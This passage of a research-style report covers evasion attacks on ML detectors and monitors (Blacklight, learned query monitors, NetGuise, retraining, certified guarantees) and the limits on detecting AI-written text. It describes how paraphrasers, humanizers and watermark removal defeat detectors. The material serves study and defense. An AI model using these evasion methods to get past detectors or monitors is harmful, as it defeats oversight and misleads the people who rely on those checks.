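| Learned monitor | 0% | 30% | 0% | 2% |

Blacklight would have looked excellent if tested only with the ordinary attacks. The learned monitor held up much better against the adapted attacks, even though they had trained against it. When the attacks and the monitor both kept learning, the attacks' best success rates ranged from 1% to 36%, depending on the images, the classifier and the attack.

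The monitor had little effect on the classifier's accuracy on ordinary users' images, which was about 91.5% with the monitor and 91.7% without it. The tests used one attacker at a time and only 100 attacks per setting, so they are weak evidence of how a monitor would affect a service with millions of users, many of whom may innocently submit similar items. A monitor also can't detect tests that an attacker runs on a surrogate or a downloaded copy.

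### Frequent retraining

Retraining makes old evasions less reliable. When elShehaby and Matrawy retrained their network detectors, attacks prepared against the previous day's versions mostly failed. But retraining on new malware helps little if the new examples contain no evasions and the attacker can adapt to the latest version. Li and colleagues trained their undefended detector on up to 500 new files every month, and the pixel attack still succeeded every time.

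The *NetGuise* experiments let both sides adapt. A censor uses a detector to try to recognise blocked applications from the first 30 packets of a connection. NetGuise pads and delays packets to make the traffic look like a particular permitted application. In each round, the researchers trained NetGuise against the current detector, then trained a new detector on the original traffic and the latest disguised traffic.

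| Times the censor had retrained | Disguises that worked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% |
| 1 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% |

The censor gained less with each round of retraining. The researchers argue that catching the remaining disguises would mean blocking more legitimate traffic, though they didn't measure this. Retraining worked far better against cruder methods. One that applied the same pattern of changes to all traffic fell from 18.4% to 8.2% after a single round.

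The success rates in the table are upper limits, because NetGuise had access to all 30 packets before altering the first. When it had to alter each packet as it came, it succeeded only 33.2% of the time on one data set and 5.6% on another, even though the censor had not retrained its detector.

Measuring more of the connection helped the censor more than four rounds of retraining did. A detector that examined 100 packets cut the success rate to 26.1% and was just as accurate on ordinary traffic. But NetGuise still disguised only the first 30 packets, so the attack was not adapted to this defence. A user who knew about the longer window could disguise more packets, though this would slow the connection.

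The researchers also tested a detector that used only the direction of each packet, which NetGuise can't change. Only 2.74% of disguises evaded it, but the detector was nearly useless. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed items and false alarms, dropped from 97.2% to 41.5%.

Retraining can also leave a defence weak against earlier attacks. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) reports that this can happen after many rounds of attack and retraining, even when the defence is very effective against the latest attack. A defender can reduce this risk by keeping old evasions in the training data, but the data then grows and training takes longer.

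### Certified guarantees

A certified guarantee is a proof that no attack of a specified kind can change a detector's classification. A monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a feature value rises, can provide one against attackers who can only raise feature values. A flagged file then stays flagged however many such changes the attacker makes.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any detector that resists a given list of changes is equivalent to a monotonic classifier applied to suitably processed features. Designers therefore know what form a robust detector can take, but not how to find the features or whether an accurate detector of this form exists.

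The guarantee covers only the changes on the list. ERDALT also has a proof, but the proof holds only if designers know during training every effect the attacker's changes could have. ERDALT learns those effects from examples, which may be incomplete, so the ERDALT paper describes the method as only empirically robust.

The other main approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of each item and takes the majority verdict. Suppose a filter makes copies of a message that each keep a random 1% of its words, and classifies 95% of the copies as spam. If a spammer replaces 44 words, at most 44% of the copies contain a replaced word, so the filter still classifies at least 51% as spam, whatever the new words are. With 45 replacements, a majority is no longer guaranteed. A filter that classifies messages from 1% of their words will also make many mistakes.

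Gimenez and colleagues cite a version for Windows malware that significantly lowered accuracy. They also object that limits on the size of a change make little sense for malware, because victims never see the code.

These guarantees don't limit false alarms. For example, a detector that flags every file can't be evaded. Gimenez and colleagues' monotonic network on 40 features had the guarantee, but its AUC was 69.0%, where 50% is random guessing and 100% is perfect detection.

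### Which methods raise the attacker's costs?

A method raises the attacker's costs if evasion remains more difficult for someone who knows about it.

| Method | Did the tested attacker adapt to the defence? | What an informed attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating the response | No | Choose a change the designer left out |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Make larger changes, or a different kind of change |
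| Costly features and ERDALT | Only by testing files against it | Pay for the costly change, or find a cheap one the designer missed |
| Several networks with rewriting | No | Find wording that survives the rewriting |
| Learned monitor | Yes | Vary the tests, or practise on a surrogate |
| Retraining | Yes | Prepare new evasions after each update |
| Certified guarantee | Not applicable, since it is a proof | Make a change the proof doesn't cover |

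The evidence that a defense makes evasion harder is strongest for adversarial training, learned monitors and retraining, because adaptive attackers did worse against all three. The argument for using features that are hard for attackers to change is sound, but the tests are weaker. This defense depends on the designer judging correctly which changes are hard, and a new tool can suddenly make a hard change easy. Tests of ERDALT and ARHOCD have so far shown only that they block published attacks, as Blacklight did before anyone adapted an attack to it. They may also resist adapted attacks, but nobody has yet tried hard enough to break them this way.

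Defenses that obstruct different parts of an attack can also reinforce each other. In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' experiments, the adapted random search succeeded 100% of the time against adversarial training alone, 30% against the learned monitor alone, and 9% against both together.

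## Are there limits that no detector can pass?

No detector can separate an unwanted item from an identical harmless one. Machine-written text is the clearest case, because a person could have typed any sentence that a language model produces. Researchers have worked out how much this overlap limits detection, but existing detectors often perform much worse than the limit allows. Some fail because they measure the wrong features, which their designers can fix.

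### How far apart are human and machine text?

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distribution here is a list of every possible text with the probability that a given source produces it. If *H*(*x*) is the probability that a person writes text *x*, and *M*(*x*) the probability that a machine does, then:

TV = ½ × sum over all texts *x* of |*H*(*x*) − *M*(*x*)|

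Suppose only four texts were possible.

| Text | Probability from a person | Probability from a machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so TV is 0.2. A detector that flags only text D catches 30% of machine texts and raises false alarms on 10% of human ones. The gap between those two rates equals TV, and no other rule can make it wider:

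detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV

If half of all texts come from machines, this detector is wrong 40% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the formula for the lowest possible error rate in that case, ½ × (1 − TV). At a TV of 0, the best detector is no better than a coin toss. Perfect detection needs a TV of 1, which means no text could come from both sources.

### The limit on ranking

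Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) turned this into a limit on AUC in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* AUC, which papers on this subject usually call AUROC, is here the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more suspicious than a random human one. For any detector:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the previous one because AUC is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and each detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV.

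| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A university can catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing 1% of honest students only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least 0.89. At a TV of 0.5, a detector could have a respectable AUC and still miss about half of the machine text at the same false-positive rate.

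The proof is sound, but it limits detectors severely only if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink as language models get better at imitating people. They tested this on four sizes of GPT-2, an early model, by sorting its vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups instead of words. The larger models' output was closer to human text. But grouping words can only hide differences, so the true TV may have been much higher. They acknowledged that estimating it from samples is extremely hard.

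A detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV), so a working detector's results give a minimum for TV. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages and on machine text. According to The Decoder, none of the three missed more than 0.7% of the text that models wrote from simple prompts, and two, Pangram and GPTZero, raised no false alarms. That puts the minimum at about 0.99 for those kinds of text. Despite years of progress in language models, their ordinary prose had evidently not become hard to recognise.

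Detection became much worse when the models imitated an author's style from samples of the author's writing. The limit applies to any two distributions, and an attacker can choose how the machine writes.

### More text as evidence

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. Someone checking whether a program runs a social media account can collect hundreds of the account's posts.

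Suppose 60% of a program's posts open with a word like "Furthermore", compared with 40% of a person's, and the posts are otherwise alike. TV is 0.2 for a single post, and a guess based on one post is right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 25 independent posts is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 posts this rises to 98%. In general, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to:

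(1 / TV²) × log [1 / (1 − target AUC)]

If TV is a tenth as large, the detector needs about a hundred times as many samples.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea and found that a simple detector's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source together. Combining two independent scores that follow bell curves would raise an AUC of 73% to only about 81%, so training on pairs probably helped in some other way too.

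Collecting more samples doesn't help if human and machine text have identical distributions, because the samples then contain no evidence of their source. The method also assumes that all the samples have the same source, which isn't true of an account that a person and a program share. Related samples add less evidence than independent ones, so the detector needs more of them, and a teacher with one essay may have no others to collect. *Who Wrote This?* points out that a longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's error rate need not approach zero as the text gets longer.

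The writer can also reduce TV further. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) analyses an idealised process that rewrites a text repeatedly. Each tenfold cut in TV takes roughly the same number of extra rewrites, while the detector needs a hundred times as many samples to stay as accurate. But the process also needs a hundred times as many human texts for calibration with each cut. Commercial rewriting tools may not behave like this process.

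### Paraphrasing in 2023 and now

The best-known early test is *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, in which Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They tested it against DetectGPT, which relies on the fact that machine text tends to use wording to which a language model assigns a higher probability than to close alternatives. At a false alarm rate of 1%, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of texts by a version of GPT-2 before paraphrasing and 4.6% afterwards. DIPPER paraphrased each text only once and did not check the result against the detector.

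DIPPER is much less effective against newer detectors. Of the nine that Shill and Nandi (2026) tested in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the best at a 1% false alarm rate was Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models. It caught 74% of machine texts before DIPPER paraphrased them and 68% afterwards. Shill and Nandi think DIPPER leaves recognisable traces of its own. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms worked better, cutting Binoculars' detection rate to 30%. Shill and Nandi also cite a system that was trained to evade detectors and reduced the average detection rate to 0.1%.

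People can now buy "humanizers", which rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Jabarian and Imas reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (August 2025) that Pangram was the only detector they tested that kept false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder, GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable to humanizers.

Three studies from 2026 give very different results for humanized text:

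- Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested reviews of scientific papers.
- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested abstracts of published papers.
- Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested news and speeches from US government agencies. Their detectors included Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question.

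| Text | Detector | Caught before humanizing | Caught after | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | Pangram | 100% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Peer reviews | GPTZero | 96.7% | 86.7% | 1% |
| Peer reviews | Binoculars | 51.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts, 2013–15 | Pangram | 80.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Abstracts, 2013–15 | GPTZero | 55.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Agency texts | Jev | 72.8% | 56.5% | 5% |
| Agency texts | Binoculars | 5.4% | 8.2% | 5% |

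Detection rates before humanizing are lower for abstracts partly because many were human-written abstracts that a model had only reworded. Pangram caught 97.4% of the abstracts that a model wrote from scratch based on the article.

Saha et al. and Karr et al. both used a humanizer from the company Undetectable AI, yet Pangram did far better on the reviews. It labelled another 48.2% of the humanized reviews "Mixed", so it detected some machine involvement in 92.8% of them. The two studies used texts written by different models and different versions of Pangram, and the reviews were longer, but neither study shows which of these differences mattered. A detector's result against one humanizer is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against the next version of that humanizer.

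A detector trained on humanized text may resist evasion better. In *DAMAGE* (2025), researchers from the company behind Pangram trained a humanizer to evade their own detector, which still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output. This was an adaptive attack, but the company was testing its own product.

Humanizers also damage some of the text. Wang and colleagues checked the output of 11 commercial tools for changes to numbers, names and passages in quotation marks. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted passages, often sample phrases rather than reported speech, but 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of documents. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some of the abstracts that evaded detection may be useless to a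 careful author.

False alarms can also rise when people alter their own writing. GPTZero labelled 3% of human reviews as machine-written after a model polished them, and 65.6% after a humanizer rewrote the polished versions. In Shill and Nandi's tests, at a threshold that flagged 1% of human documents, one detector flagged 98% of them after invisible characters were inserted. Removing the characters brought the rate back to 1%.

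### Undetected or indistinguishable?

Wang and colleagues' results show that a text one detector misses can still be distinguishable from human writing. Binoculars caught 8.2% of the humanized agency texts at a false alarm rate of 5%. Its AUC was 0.654, which requires a total variation distance (TV) of only about 0.17 between these texts and human writing. But Jev caught 56.5% of the same texts at the same false alarm rate, so TV was at least about 0.5, and Binoculars had failed to use differences that were present.

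However, Jev was not ready for classroom use. Wang and colleagues chose its threshold using the same 92 human texts on which they measured false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of those texts.

A detector's failure can never prove that two kinds of text are indistinguishable, because a better detector may exist. The scores can still show whether the detector missed narrowly or by a wide margin. In a test described in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), heavy rewriting by a small language model cut one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. The rewriting mostly moved scores towards the threshold rather than well into the human range, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed texts. Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts from 2023–25 had average Pangram scores of 0.03 to 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.5, but another detector might still catch them.

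Some texts could have come from either a person or a machine, and no detector can tell which. If a message says only "Thanks, see you on Monday", a detector can at best estimate whether people or machines send it more often. Measuring more features won't help, because the detector already has the whole message. By contrast, a sensor other than a camera might have distinguished the Soviet missile launcher from the ordinary lorry it looked like.

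A malicious program does something that most harmless programs don't do, so there is usually a difference to find, even if finding it is very hard. Remote-access tools are one exception, because both administrators and intruders use them. But a machine-written essay doesn't have to differ from a human one at all, because the label depends only on who wrote it.

### Records and watermarks

Evidence about how a text was written can help when the wording doesn't show whether AI produced it. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories. Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI companies store everything their models generate and search the store for passages with a similar meaning. With 15 million stored texts, the search caught 80% to 97% of paraphrases at a false alarm rate of 1%.

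Krishna and colleagues argued that the TV limit does not apply to this method, because it doesn't depend on machine text reading differently from human text. The detector instead looks for a close match among the model's stored texts. Even if the model writes like a person in general, a person is unlikely to produce such a match by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut the method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. They also found that someone could frame a student by asking the model to paraphrase the student's essay, which would put a matching text in the store.

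A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that a language model adds as it writes. In one common design, a secret key sorts the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green ones. If half the words are green, 200 words by a person will contain about 100 green ones and rarely more than 120. A watermarked text of the same length might contain 140. The watermark is designed to increase the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, but paraphrasing replaces many of the green words.

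*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three watermarking schemes, including Google's SynthID. Among texts in which the researchers had detected a mark, paraphrasing removed it from all of them for two schemes and from 58 of 59 for SynthID. But they had detected SynthID in only 20% of marked texts, so its marks were weak even before the attack. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that the most successful paraphrasing method defeated SynthID in only 14% of samples. The two tests used different set-ups, so neither figure establishes how well SynthID resists paraphrasing in general. *VOW* (2026) describes another watermark and treats it as evidence only about text that remains relatively intact.

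### Is detecting an altered item easier than classifying it?

Another limit concerns image classifiers that can reject altered images instead of labelling them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that rejecting these images is closely linked to labelling them correctly. Many researchers had assumed that rejection would be easier, and that it might therefore keep a classifier safe even if an attacker could fool it.

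His proof resembles a method for correcting errors in messages, in which a code that can detect up to two errors can also correct one. Suppose a sender writes "yes" as 111 and "no" as 000. If one or two digits change on the way, the receiver can tell that something is wrong. If only one digit changes, the receiver can also recover the message by choosing the nearer code.

Now suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for any altered version within a distance *ε*, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that labels every version within *ε*/2 correctly:

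1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search must succeed, because the original image is within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, so the detector can't have given it a wrong label.

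The search may have to examine an enormous number of images, which could take impractically long. Tramèr assumes unlimited computation for this step, though not for training. The theorem shows that a detector that resists attacks would also provide a classifier with the same success rate against changes half as large, but that classifier may be too slow to run. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that resists attacks.

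Tramèr used this to check published results. One detector's reported performance implied a classifier that would be right 75% of the time against changes of a certain size, when the best known classifier was right 30% of the time. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Extra computation might in principle explain the gap, but Tramèr knew of no way to use it to make classifiers more robust. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to them, and later attacks broke many.

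The proof requires a true measure of distance, in which changing one item into another counts the same as changing it back. An attacker's effort is often different in each direction. For example, adding keywords to a malicious PDF is easier than removing them. The theorem can still apply to changes in a program's feature values, but it doesn't directly give a limit on how much work an attacker must do.
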